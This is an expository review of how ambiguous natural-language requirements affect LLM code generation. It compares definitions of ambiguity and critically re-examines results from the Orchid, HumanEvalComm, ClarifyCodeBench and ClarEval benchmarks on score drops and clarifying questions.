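# Ambiguous requirements in AI code generation and how tests and questions resolve them

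## What makes a programming request ambiguous

A requirement describes in ordinary language what a program should do. It is ambiguous if it fits several programs that behave differently, as requirements often do. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what to build, has long studied this problem, but mostly for human programmers, who can ask the customer for clarification. A large language model usually returns a program straight away, and that program does one specific thing on each input even where the requirement doesn't specify what it should do.

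The model takes in the requirement as text, often with the function's name and input types, and writes the program one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and picks one, usually with some randomness, so two runs on the same requirement can produce different programs. The programs a model produces for one requirement are called its candidate programs.

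Researchers judge a program by running it. A benchmark pairs each requirement with a reference solution, which its makers treat as correct, and with hidden tests, which are inputs and expected outputs that the model never sees. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example. A user asked for a function that reports whether an array contains any duplicate element. The model's function compared each element with every element, including itself, so it returned True for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] when the test expected False. The failure was recorded in a log that the model couldn't see, and the user then described the fix in words.

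The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks on which a single generated program passes all the hidden tests. One program per task makes for a noisy estimate, so researchers often draw n programs, count the c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − binom(n − c, k) / binom(n, k),

where binom(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. This estimates the chance that at least one of k programs passes. For k = 1 it is simply c/n, which the researchers then average over all tasks.

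Hidden tests normally specify one expected output for each input, so they allow only one interpretation of each requirement. A program that follows another sensible interpretation fails just as a broken program does.

### One request, three programs

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Orchid, a benchmark of ambiguous requirements. One requirement asks for a function that must "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of integers while keeping the remaining elements in their original order. The paper gives two readings, A and B below, but the wording also allows a third, C.

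- **Reading A** drops every value that occurs more than once.
- **Reading B** keeps the first occurrence of each value and drops later ones.
- **Reading C** keeps the last occurrence of each value and drops earlier ones.

| Input | A: drop repeated values | B: keep first | C: keep last |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5] | [1, 3, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] | [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] |
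| [1, 2, 1] | [2] | [1, 2] | [2, 1] |

The list [1, 2, 3] has no repeated value, so all three programs return it unchanged and a test on it cannot tell them apart. A distinguishing input for two candidate programs is one on which they return different outputs. The longer list, which is Yang and colleagues' example, distinguishes A from B and from C. It does not distinguish B from C, because its equal values are adjacent and keeping either copy gives the same result. The list [1, 2, 1] distinguishes all three.

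Any list with a repeated value distinguishes reading A from reading B, but only some of these lists distinguish B from C, namely those in which the values' first occurrences come in a different order from their last occurrences. On [1, 2, 1, 2], for example, B and C both return [1, 2].

Now suppose a model writes five programs for this requirement, one that follows A and four that follow B. If the hidden tests follow A, pass@1 is 0.2. If they follow B, it is 0.8. The code is identical in both cases. (With tests that follow A, pass@5 is still 1, since one program in five passes, so a high score at large k can sit on top of a good deal of disagreement about what the task was.)

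Reading C is the default in Common Lisp, though it may look contrived. According to LispWorks' *Function REMOVE-DUPLICATES, DELETE-DUPLICATES*, the standard function discards the earlier of two matching elements unless the caller asks for the opposite, so it turns (a b c b d d e) into (a c b d e). The Python library pandas, which handles tables, has a single option for duplicate rows that can keep the first (the default), the last, or none. Its documentation describes the setting that keeps none, which is reading A, as "Drop all duplicates". The reference page for Wolfram's *DeleteDuplicates* uses almost the same phrase, "deletes all duplicates", for a function that keeps the first occurrence of each element, which is reading B. Professional programmers wrote both pages for other programmers, yet the words alone do not determine the behaviour.

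An example in the requirement can show which interpretation is intended. *Hints-In-Browser* (2024), a study of automatic feedback for people learning to program, includes an exercise that asks for a new list with all repeated occurrences removed. The exercise adds that [5, 2, 1, 2, 3] should become [5, 2, 1, 3], so the program must keep the first occurrence of each value. Removing every copy of a repeated value would give [5, 1, 3], and keeping the last occurrence would give [5, 1, 2, 3].

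### Two definitions

Yang and colleagues define ambiguity by comparing readings of the text. Take a requirement R and the set of all its plausible interpretations. For an interpretation I, write I(x) for the output that is correct on input x under that interpretation. Then R is ambiguous for code generation only when the set contains two interpretations I and J, and there is some input x, such that

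I(x) ≠ J(x).

Two readings that sound different but always produce the same output do not make a request ambiguous. In the worked example, the input [1, 2, 1] produces a different output under each reading.

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, start from programs and a user. They split a problem statement into stated requirements, which any correct solution has to satisfy, and context, which only influences which solution somebody prefers. Let H be the set of all programs that satisfy the stated requirements, and G the set of programs that are really acceptable, meaning those that pass the hidden tests or that meet the user's own needs. The task is ambiguous when

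G ⊊ H,

that is, when every acceptable program satisfies the stated requirements but some programs satisfy them without being acceptable. If a user wants reading B, then H holds programs for A, B and C, and G holds only programs for B.

On the worked example the definitions agree. They come apart in other cases, and the cases are informative.

A user might ask for a list with one copy of each value, planning to sort the result. For [1, 2, 1], a program that keeps the first copy returns [1, 2], and one that keeps the last returns [2, 1]. The requirement is therefore ambiguous under Yang and colleagues' definition. There is no ambiguity to resolve under Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition, because this user would accept either program. Another user who made the same request might care about the order.

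Conversely, a task can be ambiguous under only Kobalczyk and colleagues' definition when programs differ in ways that never show in the output. The program that Yang and colleagues print for reading A scans the whole list again for each element, which is slow on long lists. Somebody with a million integers might reject it and accept a faster program with identical outputs. If the request did not mention speed, the slow program is in H but outside G, so the task is ambiguous for Kobalczyk and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' definition does not cover this difference, since both programs have the same functionality.

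Kobalczyk and colleagues also assume that whether a program satisfies the stated requirements, and so belongs in H, is objective, the same for every user and every model. This works well when the requirements are tests, which a program either passes or fails, but less well for a phrase like "remove duplicate occurrences", because people can disagree about whether a program that keeps the last copy satisfies it. If the requirements are only tests, H also becomes enormous. A program that always returns [1, 2, 3], for example, passes the test that [1, 2, 3] should come back unchanged. Programs like this exist for any finite set of tests, so the definition, taken literally, makes nearly every task ambiguous. In practice, Kobalczyk and colleagues approximate H with a sample of programs from a language model, which rarely writes programs like these. Sampling therefore filters out most such programs,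 which Yang and colleagues rule out with the word "plausible".

Defining ambiguity by comparing readings is more practical for someone who has only the text of the request, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which programs the user would accept. The definition based on the user's accepted programs better explains why asking a clarifying question can be worthwhile and when it isn't.

### Who decides what is plausible

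Only plausible interpretations should count when deciding whether a requirement is ambiguous. Otherwise every requirement would be ambiguous, since a determined reader can take any sentence to mean almost anything. No formula defines "plausible", so someone has to judge which interpretations qualify.

Yang and colleagues built Orchid from tasks in two existing benchmarks with clear wording, HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each requirement four times, once for each type of ambiguity. A second agent, built on the same model, checked whether the rewritten text had the intended type, would affect the implementation and sounded natural, and sent failures back for up to five rounds. Human curators then inspected the 1,312 variants of 328 tasks. They checked that the original behaviour was still one plausible reading and that at least one other plausible reading led to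 a functionally different program. Inspection and revision took over 246 hours of work, or about eleven minutes per variant. The curators did not individually check the other 3,904 variants, from 976 tasks, and the paper reports results for those separately.

For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two PhD students removed information from 419 programming problems and had to confirm that the remaining context did not reliably resolve the ambiguity. They worked independently at first, then cross-checked each other's edits and resolved disagreements by discussion.

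In both procedures, the people who judge the ambiguous text have the original in front of them. This is a weakness, because a curator who has read the precise version will tend to see it as a natural reading of the vague one. One of Orchid's examples suggests that this happened. The requirement asks for the product of the digits of a positive integer, and the paper gives two interpretations, multiplying all the digits or multiplying only the odd ones. For 3526 the results are 180 and 15. Hardly anyone who saw only that requirement would think of the odd digits, so the second reading presumably comes from a source task that mentioned them. If the tests follow the odd-digit version, a model that multiplies all the digits gets no credit, even though it has read the requirement correctly by any ordinary standard.

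Independent usage, where it exists, is a better check on whether a reading is plausible. Reading C of the worked example passes this check because the designers of a programming language made it their default without any benchmark in mind. Most requirements have no such record, so the number of "plausible" readings depends on who counts them.

### Kinds of ambiguity

Yang and colleagues sort ambiguities into four types, based on which aspect of the language allows different readings. The types follow a 2015 survey of software requirements by Shah and Jinwala.

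*Lexical* ambiguity sits in a single word. An Orchid requirement asks for the strings that contain a given "pattern", which could mean a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a small notation in which a dot, for instance, stands for any character. With the pattern `a.c` and the strings `abc` and `a.c`, the literal reading keeps only `a.c`, and the regular-expression reading keeps both. (The paper's own input is the pattern `a*` with the strings `aaa`, `aa`, `a` and `b`, and it gives the first three as the regular-expression result. Python's search would return all four, because `a*` also matches the empty string. It is easy to be wrong about what a reading implies until someone runs it.)

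*Syntactic* ambiguity comes from the grammar. Orchid's example asks for a program that will sort a list and return the unique elements "in it", where "it" might be the sorted list or the original one. The example is shaky because the program for the second reading uses a Python set, which doesn't guarantee any particular order. Fang and colleagues give a clearer example, "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For A = 2 and B = 3, that is 25 or 7. The problem allows only positive integers, for which the two expressions are never equal, so every valid input is a distinguishing input, unlike in the worked example.

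*Semantic* ambiguity arises from a phrase or sentence as a whole. Yang and colleagues classify "duplicate occurrences" as this type. *Vagueness* is the absence of a necessary detail. For example, one Orchid requirement is to shift the digits of a number circularly "in a direction", without specifying which. Shifting 123 by one place gives 312 to the right and 231 to the left.

These types can overlap. For example, the ambiguity in "duplicate occurrences" arguably comes from the word "duplicate", which would make it lexical. Yang and colleagues exclude pragmatic ambiguity, which depends on implied intentions and assumptions, because it rarely appears in requirements for single functions.

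Fang and colleagues sort by the detail that the programmer lacks, and attach a sample question to each of their ten types. They are:

- terminology (what do the symbols in the grid stand for?)
- behaviour (modify the original object or return a new one?)
- edge cases (what to return when no solution exists?)
- indices and ranges (do positions start at 0 or at 1?)
- ordering and atomicity (apply the updates one by one or all at once?)
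- output format (one answer per line?)
- comparison rules (how to break ties?)
- units (seconds or minutes?)
- collection semantics (what makes an element active?)
- numerical precision (how many decimal places?)

The lists differ partly because each group made its data differently. Fang and colleagues only deleted text, one to three details per task, so most of their cases would count as vagueness in Orchid's terms, and their list in effect subdivides that type. Orchid's other three types cover text that is present but can be read in two ways. The linguistic list is probably more useful for editing requirements, since it helps identify the words to change. The list of missing details is closer to what a clarifying question has to contain. The worked example fits more than one category in that list, because "duplicate" is an undefined term, but the choice between the first and last copy could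 equally go under behaviour.

The sample question about behaviour also shows that the output-based definition is incomplete. A program can return a shortened copy of the list and leave the original unchanged, or it can shorten the original itself. Both versions may return the same value, but the second affects any other code that still uses the original list. Common Lisp has two functions for this reason, `remove-duplicates` and `delete-duplicates`, and only the second may modify its argument. To cover such cases, "output" has to include any lasting change the program makes.

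### Contradictions, free choices and hard tasks

Suppose a requirement says to keep the first occurrence of each value but gives an example in which [1, 2, 1] becomes [2, 1]. The requirement is contradictory because no program can satisfy both the sentence and the example. Yang and colleagues treat inconsistency as a separate matter that Orchid does not cover. In the terms of Kobalczyk and colleagues, the task is not ambiguous either, because H is empty and an empty set cannot strictly contain another set. A contradictory requirement can still become ambiguous if a reader assumes that either the sentence or the example is a mistake, since either one could then reflect the intent.

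Leaving the implementation open is harmless by comparison. A program for reading B can store the values already processed in a set or a list, and the user will see the same output, which is why Orchid's curators rejected variants that differed only in style. A requirement can also leave the output open. If it asks for any one of the most frequent values, then both 1 and 2 are correct for [1, 1, 2, 2]. Two correct programs may return different results, and the user doesn't need to clarify anything. Yang and colleagues' definition allows only one correct output per input, so it needs a small amendment to cover this case, with each interpretation assigning every input a set of acceptable outputs.

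Kobalczyk and colleagues explicitly distinguish ambiguous requirements from model uncertainty, the distinction that causes the most trouble in practice. Ambiguity depends on which programs satisfy the stated requirements, not on the model. Model uncertainty is the spread of the programs a model generates. This spread can be wide even when the task is clear, because the task is too hard for the model or because the model hallucinates.

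Two of the failures that Fang and colleagues attribute to ambiguity look like plain errors. In one problem, the program must find a shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted the sample in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model's program then appended the whole reversed string, which gives ABCCBA. This was wrong because the requirement still included the word "shortest". The other problem describes a stack of 100 cards and at most 100 operations, each of which adds or removes a card. The annotators deleted the guarantee that the stack has at least one card before each removal, and the model's program started from an empty stack and crashed. The guarantee was redundant because the requirement still mentioned the 100 cards, and a stack of 100 cards cannot run out before the 100th removal. Both deletions removed a helpful reminder without creating a second plausible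 interpretation. Some of the drop in pass@1 that a benchmark reports after such deletions may therefore measure how much models rely on redundant hints.

Statisticians divide uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from the data or the task itself. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) classes ambiguous questions as aleatoric, because a model may know the answer and still give several valid responses when the question permits them. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard view that more data or better modelling can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric. With programming requests, however, a single reply from the user can settle what extra training cannot, such as whether that user wants [2], [1, 2] or [2, 1] back from [1, 2, 1].

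It is hard to separate the two from the outside. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* acknowledges that nobody can fully disentangle them, and assumes that its curated question sets contain little ambiguity. With code, an observer who sees five candidate programs return different outputs cannot tell from that alone whether the requirement allowed all of them or the model got some wrong. Agreement among the programs doesn't rule out ambiguity either. A model whose training data mostly kept first occurrences might implement reading B five times out of five, and a user who wanted reading A would get the wrong program every time.

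## What models do with an ambiguous request

A language model given an ambiguous requirement usually writes a program for one interpretation and doesn't mention the others. Researchers have studied this mostly on single-function tasks. Some compare a model's scores on clear and ambiguous versions of the same task, and others let the model ask questions and count how often it does.

### How far the scores fall

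Yang and colleagues ran six models on Orchid's 1,304 tasks, using each task's original wording and its four ambiguous rewrites (5,216 rewrites in all). Before the rewriting, a parser removed the requirements' sample inputs and outputs, which often show which reading is intended. The curators checked two subsets of 164 tasks each, Orchid-HEval (from HumanEval+) and Orchid-BCB (from BigCodeBench), but not the remaining tasks, which form Orchid-BCB-Expand.

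Each model wrote five programs per requirement, which were scored on the source task's hidden tests. Ambiguous wording lowered pass@1 by 7.22 percentage points on average. The oldest model, GPT-4, came out in March 2023 and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, so these results come from models well behind those in use in late 2026.

One model accounts for much of that average. On Orchid-BCB, pass@1 changed as follows, in percentage points:

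| Model | Original score (%) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B | 6.22 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.59 | −0.49 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 42.80 | −3.17 | +1.71 | −7.56 | +0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.05 | −8.78 | −0.37 | −5.98 | −3.98 |
| Claude-3.5 | 41.22 | −6.71 | +0.24 | −4.04 | −3.44 |
| GPT-4 | 45.24 | −29.14 | −28.65 | −30.12 | −29.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.90 | −4.27 | +0.04 | −10.12 | −2.31 |

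GPT-4 loses about 29 points on one subset, whatever the type of ambiguity, and between 27 and 32 points on Orchid-BCB-Expand. No other model loses much more than 10 points on either subset. GPT-4's losses on Orchid-HEval are typical, ranging from 3.66 to 12.56 points.

It is doubtful that ambiguity caused GPT-4's drop, though Yang and colleagues take the result as a sign that high scores on clear requirements don't guarantee stability under ambiguity. The syntactic rewrites lowered GPT-4's score by almost 29 points but did not lower the other five models' scores on average. If ambiguity had split GPT-4's five programs between two readings, at least one would often have passed, and pass@5 would have fallen much less than pass@1. Pass@5 fell by 29 to 31 points, so on the affected tasks all five programs tended to fail. GPT-4 could have followed an unintended reading in all five programs, but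 it would have had to do so under all four kinds of rewriting, on tasks where the other models mostly followed the intended one.

A technical fault seems likelier, such as answers in a format that the test software could not process. A similar fault affected an earlier benchmark, *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024), where DeepSeek Chat scored 12.8% on clear problems and 26.32% on deliberately damaged ones. Wu and Fard traced the lower score to the many answers that lacked the markup that identifies code and so failed every test. This explanation remains a guess for Orchid, since Yang and colleagues used the same prompt format and settings for every version of a task.

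The guess affects the headline average, a fall of about 4.4 points without GPT-4's eight figures on the two BigCodeBench subsets. Claude-3.5 also has an outlier, a loss of 31.10 points on the syntactic variants of Orchid-HEval, although it loses nothing on those of Orchid-BCB. Excluding the 31.10-point loss as well brings the average fall to about 4.0.

### What a fall in pass@1 measures

The hidden tests accept only the original reading of each task, so a model's pass@1 can fall even if it writes code as well as before. A model that wrote flawless programs but chose between two readings at random would score 50%.

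Compared with that, the losses on Orchid are small. DeepSeek-V3 passes 81.22% of the original tasks in Orchid-HEval and 74.15% of the semantic variants, so it must usually have implemented the original reading. This could be because the model judged well what people normally mean, because many rewrites left the original reading the obvious one, or because the model had seen the task before. HumanEval is public, and *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 8 to 18% of the benchmark overlaps directly with training data. A model that has memorised a task may recognise it from the function's name alone. It can't rely on memorisation for private code, so the losses there could be larger.

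The rest of the task description matters too. Akli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini damage task descriptions by deleting one constraint, replacing precise words with vaguer ones, or adding typing and formatting errors, then ran ten models on the results. On HumanEval, where a description averages 231 characters, 40 programs started passing for every 100 that started failing. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with long descriptions, explicit constraints and sample outputs, 99 started passing for every 100 that started failing, so the net effect was close to zero.

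One example shows how the rest of a long description can help a reader recover missing words. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of an array of n "distinct positive integers" in which no two different elements add up to k. The damaged version omits "distinct positive" and, read literally, has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as small as one likes. But it still includes a sample with the answer 18 for n = 5 and k = 4. That is the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so a reader who checks the sample can work out both missing words.

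Akli and colleagues interpret the near-zero result on LiveCodeBench as harm and benefit cancelling out. In the example they print, a model used the wrong formula for a route problem, then the right one after they deleted an upper limit on road lengths. They believe the limit had steered it towards a memorised solution. The deletion didn't create a second reading of the task, so this is sensitivity to wording more than ambiguity. Random variation would also produce equal numbers of gains and losses, since any change in the prompt can make a borderline program pass or fail. They found 69 tasks that improved consistently across several models, which is evidence against pure chance. However, with 1,055 problems, ten models and three kinds of damage, chance would produce some tasks like that.

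At the other extreme, Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, report that GPT-4o passed 89.02% of tasks after clarification and only 8.94% before. Their rewriting is much more drastic. In one example, a request for the sum of all even numbers in a list becomes "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." No programmer could recover the task from that. (The 8.94% is an average over three kinds of rewriting. The score for each kind, like the 89.02%, matches a whole number out of 164, the size of HumanEval, so this experiment probably didn't cover the 750 source tasks of the full benchmark.)

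A rewrite can lower a model's score by 4 points or by 80, depending on how much information it removes and how much of that the model can infer from the remaining text. These figures don't measure how much ambiguity reduces performance in ordinary use, because nobody has matched the rewrites to how often real requests have gaps or how severe those gaps are.

### Whether a model's programs disagree

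Yang and colleagues also measured how often programs written for the same requirement behave differently. Five programs form ten pairs. A pair conflicts if the two programs don't pass exactly the same hidden tests, and the conflict rate is the share of pairs that conflict. In the worked example, four programs follow reading B and one follows reading A. If the tests include a list with a repeated value, four of the ten pairs conflict, a rate of 40%.

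On Orchid-HEval, GPT-4's conflict rate rose from 14.09% on the original requirements to 28.29% on the ambiguous ones. DeepSeek-V3's rose from 6.83% to 17.45%, and Qwen-2.5-Coder's from 5.67% to 22.07%. Claude-3.5's rose less, from 16.83% to 21.16%. On Orchid-BCB, CodeLlama's rate fell slightly, but CodeLlama solves only 6% of those tasks in their original form, so its pairs mostly compare two incorrect programs.

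Some conflict between programs has nothing to do with ambiguity. About half of GPT-4's 28% conflict rate was already present with the original requirements, presumably because some of its programs had bugs. Ambiguity accounts for an even smaller share of the disagreement between models. On Orchid-BCB, programs from different models conflicted in 51.04% of pairs when the requirement was clear and 57.28% when it was ambiguous.

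The measure also misses some disagreement because it compares which tests pass and ignores the outputs. For example, if the tests follow reading A, and on [1, 2, 1] reading B gives [1, 2] and reading C gives [2, 1], both fail. The measure counts them as agreeing even though a user would see different results.

Even with those reservations, agreement was high. In roughly 72% of pairs, GPT-4's programs for an ambiguous requirement passed exactly the same tests. A user who ran the model twice would often have seen no sign that the request had a second reading, which limits how much ambiguity anyone can detect by comparing sampled programs.

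### Asking the model whether a requirement is ambiguous

A model might detect an ambiguity even if it writes code without mentioning it. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave five of the models both the original and the ambiguous requirements, told them not to write code, and asked whether the text was ambiguous and, if so, why. GPT-4 graded the answers against reference explanations, and its grades agreed with human judgement on 96% of a sample of 50.

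Claude-3.5 had a recall of 97.0% on the lexical variants of Orchid-HEval, meaning that it flagged 97.0% of the ambiguous requirements. Its precision was 50.8%, meaning that only 50.8% of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, recall r and precision p determine the share f of clear requirements that the model also flagged:

f = r(1 − p) / p.

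The share of clear requirements flagged as ambiguous is f = 0.970 × 0.492 / 0.508, or about 0.94. Claude-3.5 would therefore have flagged about 159 of 164 ambiguous requirements and 154 of 164 clear ones, a precision of about 51%. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have a precision of 50%, so Claude-3.5's answer is almost no help in telling whether a requirement is ambiguous.

The other models flagged fewer requirements as ambiguous but were not much better at telling ambiguous requirements from clear ones. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest precision in the study, 58.5%, on the vagueness variants of Orchid-HEval, with a recall of 88.4%. By the same formula, it flagged about 63% of the clear requirements. CodeLlama did worse than chance on the syntactic variants of Orchid-BCB, where it flagged about 30% of the ambiguous requirements and 49% of the clear ones.

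Some of the false alarms may be real ambiguities, because the calculation treats every original requirement as clear, and a benchmark's makers can overlook an ambiguity, particularly in a text without sample outputs. The form of the question probably contributes too, since the model is prompted to look for a second reading and nearly any sentence has a conceivable one. These models may well have been able to list alternative readings but not to judge which ones a programmer should worry about.

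Yang and colleagues also conclude that models are poor at locating an ambiguity, which seems too harsh. They based this on how few answers were in the category for locating one, but they put each answer in only one category, and answers that offered plausible interpretations went into a higher category than those that only pointed to the ambiguous words. On the lexical variants of Orchid-HEval, 59.8% of Claude-3.5's answers were in that top category and 6.1% were in the locating category, so about two thirds at least located the ambiguity. The corresponding total on Orchid-BCB was 27.5%, which is a real weakness, but a different one on different tasks.

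### Whether models ask when they can

A developer who wants a model to ask questions before it codes has to give it a way to ask. HumanEvalComm was an early test of whether models ask when they have that option, though the models it tested are now very old. Wu and Fard edited the 164 HumanEval problems by hand into 762 versions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, or combined two of these faults. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking the Communication Competence of Code Generation for LLMs and LLM Agent* (Wu and Fard, 2024), gives the main instruction, which let the model either write Python code or ask clarifying questions. Wu and Fard used the share of first replies without code to measure how often models asked.

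The share of modified problems that models answered without code ranged from 4.82% for CodeQwen1.5 Chat to 37.93% for DeepSeek Chat. For ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, the share was 14.21%, and its pass@1 dropped from 65.58% to 31.34%. ChatGPT asked questions much more often when text was missing (31.68%) than when it was ambiguous (5.84%).

Part of that difference comes from how hard it is to write a problem that requires a clarifying question. One original problem requires every element of a list to be "incremented by 1", and the ambiguous version changes this to "incremented by a number". The samples still show [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4], so a model that adds 1 without asking has read the requirement correctly. Wu and Fard say that ambiguous wording alone often failed to make a question necessary, because samples and function names revealed the answer. They therefore mixed in incorrect alternatives,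 such as an instruction to sort an array "descendingly or ascendingly". As a result, their ambiguous category combines ambiguity with error, and some of the responses they counted as not asking a question were reasonable.

Wu and Fard also graded the quality of the questions, using GPT-3.5 as the judge, but those grades are not usable. CodeQwen1.5 Chat replied without code to fewer than 5% of problems, yet the judge labeled 41.68% of its replies as having good questions. They acknowledge that the judge sometimes gave high grades to replies that contained no question.

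Getting a model to ask more questions turned out to be easy. Wu and Fard built a procedure called Okanagan in which ChatGPT writes code, looks for questions about the problem, and then rewrites the code using the answers. It asked about 72.73% of the modified problems, and pass@1 on them rose to 39.62%. On the original HumanEval problems, its pass@1 was only 27.45%, against 65.58% for ChatGPT alone, because the evaluation counted a question about a clear problem as a failure. If the code Okanagan did return was correct as often as ChatGPT's, it must have asked about roughly 58% of the clear problems, and a real user would have had to answer all those questions. Orchid later found the same failure to tell clear problems from ambiguous ones.

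#### ClarifyCodeBench

ClarifyCodeBench, published in July 2026, uses more recent models and a longer dialogue. Fang and colleagues took its 419 tasks from LiveCodeBench and deleted one detail from 199 of them, two from 169 and three from 51. They wrote one key question for each deleted detail and took its answer from the original text.

In each round, the model must either return its final code or ask exactly one question. GPT-4o judges three times whether the question matches one of the key questions, and the majority decides. If it matches, the model receives the prepared answer. Otherwise, the reply says that the point is not ambiguous. The exchange ends when the model returns code or after six rounds, and hidden tests for the original problem score the code.

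The first of the two new metrics, Turn-discounted Key Question Rate (TKQR), rewards a model for asking the key questions early. Let n be the number of questions the model asks and K the number of key questions. Set hᵢ = 1 if question i matches a key question that the model hasn't asked before, and hᵢ = 0 otherwise. Then

TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i from 1 to min(n, K)].

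The denominator is the best score that n questions could have earned. In the worked example, the two key questions are whether to keep a copy of each repeated value and, if so, which one. A model that first asks about empty lists and then whether to keep a copy has h = (0, 1) and a TKQR of 0.63 / 1.63, or 0.39. If it asks only whether to keep a copy, gets the answer yes and writes code, then n = 1, the denominator is 1, and its TKQR is 1, the maximum, even though it never asked which copy to keep. TKQR therefore measures how well a model used the questions it asked, but may not account for the ones it should have asked but didn't.

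Optimal Round Adherence (ORA) is meant to cover that gap by scoring the number of rounds. With a target T = K + 1, where the extra round is for writing the code,

ORA = exp(−(n − T)² / (2σ²)), with σ ≈ 0.425T.

The constant makes the score 0.5 when n misses the target by half of T. The definition as printed is flawed because n counts only the rounds with questions, while T also counts the coding round. A model that asks the one necessary question and then writes code has n = 1 and T = 2, so it scores 0.5 when it should score 1. A model that never asks scores 0.06. The plain number of questions is easier to interpret, and the tasks need 1.65 questions on average.

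| Model | Questions per task | TKQR | ORA | pass@1 after dialogue (%) | pass@1, complete text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2 | 35.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 34.3 | 50.0 |
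| GPT-5, thinking | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1 | 52.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions on at most 29% of tasks. In thinking mode, where the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, it asked slightly less and scored 3.9 points lower after the dialogue. Good coding and good questioning seem to be largely separate skills here. GPT-5 asked fewer than half the questions that the tasks called for, but had the highest pass@1 both with and without the missing details. Gemini-2.5-Flash asked the most questions and still had one of the lowest scores after the dialogue.

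All the models scored between 7.8 and 19.8 points lower than they did with the complete text. Akli and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no net effect when they deleted constraints from problems in the same LiveCodeBench collection. The results probably differ because Fang and colleagues required their annotators to confirm that the remaining text didn't supply the answer. When Fang and colleagues gave the models the key questions and answers in advance, scores recovered to slightly below those for the complete text, so many of the deletions had removed something the models needed.

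In the card stack and shortest palindrome tasks, the model was right not to ask a question but wrote incorrect code, and the metrics still count the missing question against it. The third failure that Fang and colleagues print is a program that timed out because it copied an entire grid at every step, and they concede that ambiguity alone didn't cause the timeout. None of the three programs is a correct solution to a different reading of its task. It isn't known how many of the 419 tasks have this problem, but the low TKQR values probably overstate how often models overlook a real ambiguity. The judge adds to the overstatement because it answers sensible questions that aren't on the annotators' list by saying there is nothing to clarify.

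Models rarely ask about every missing detail when a task has several. On tasks with one deletion, the best model asked the key question 30% of the time. On tasks with two, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time, and on tasks with three, complete success was close to zero. The low chance of noticing any one gap is enough to explain this drop, though Fang and colleagues call it a ceiling and suggest that models can't sustain clarification over several steps. Gemini-2.5-Flash found a single missing detail 27% of the time. If it found each detail independently at that rate, it would find both details on a two-deletion task in about 7% of cases and all three on a three-deletion task in about 2%. It actually found both in 8%.

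How often models ask also depends on the kind of detail that is missing. Three of the models asked for every missing detail about numerical precision and for two thirds of those about units. No model asked for more than 12.5% of the missing comparison rules, such as how to break ties, or more than 16.7% of the missing details about the contents and updating of collections. These rates are simple fractions (2/3, 1/8, 1/6), which suggests that these types have only a few cases each. The pattern is still plausible, because a missing unit is easier to notice in a sentence than a missing tie-breaking rule.

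#### The effect of an instruction to ask

Some of the same models look much better on ClarEval. Li and colleagues rewrote 750 tasks in three ways: removing the goal, removing constraints, or replacing technical terms with vague ones. They then measured the share of key intents (the aims that annotators considered necessary for a correct program) covered by the questions in an agent's first reply. The eleven agents scored between 0.774 and 0.867. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked 0.29 questions per task on ClarifyCodeBench, scored 0.852.

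Models likely ask more on ClarEval partly because of its prompt. Both benchmarks tell the model to ask if it finds an ambiguity, but ClarEval's prompt adds "Do not guess the user's intent if it is unclear" and allows several questions in one reply. Another likely reason is that ClarEval's requests are vaguer. Almost anyone would ask what "process them" means, whereas a missing tie-breaking rule is easy to overlook. Because the benchmarks differ in both respects, the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the requests. It does show that models that don't ask questions on ClarifyCodeBench may ask them under other conditions.

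ClarEval's more detailed numbers deserve less trust. Its breakdown of first-reply coverage by type of ambiguity is identical to its breakdown of a different metric, the share of missing technical constraints that an agent spots. All eleven agents also cover fewer key intents over a whole dialogue than in their first reply, even though the whole-dialogue measure counts questions from every turn. Li and colleagues report that agents recovered between 39% and 95% of missing constraints through dialogue, with a version of GPT-5 at the top and CodeLlama-70B at the bottom. The gap between those two is probably real, but the exact values may be wrong. ClarEval also doesn't test clear requirements, so it can't show whether an agent that asks good questions about vague requests also asks unnecessary ones about precise requests.

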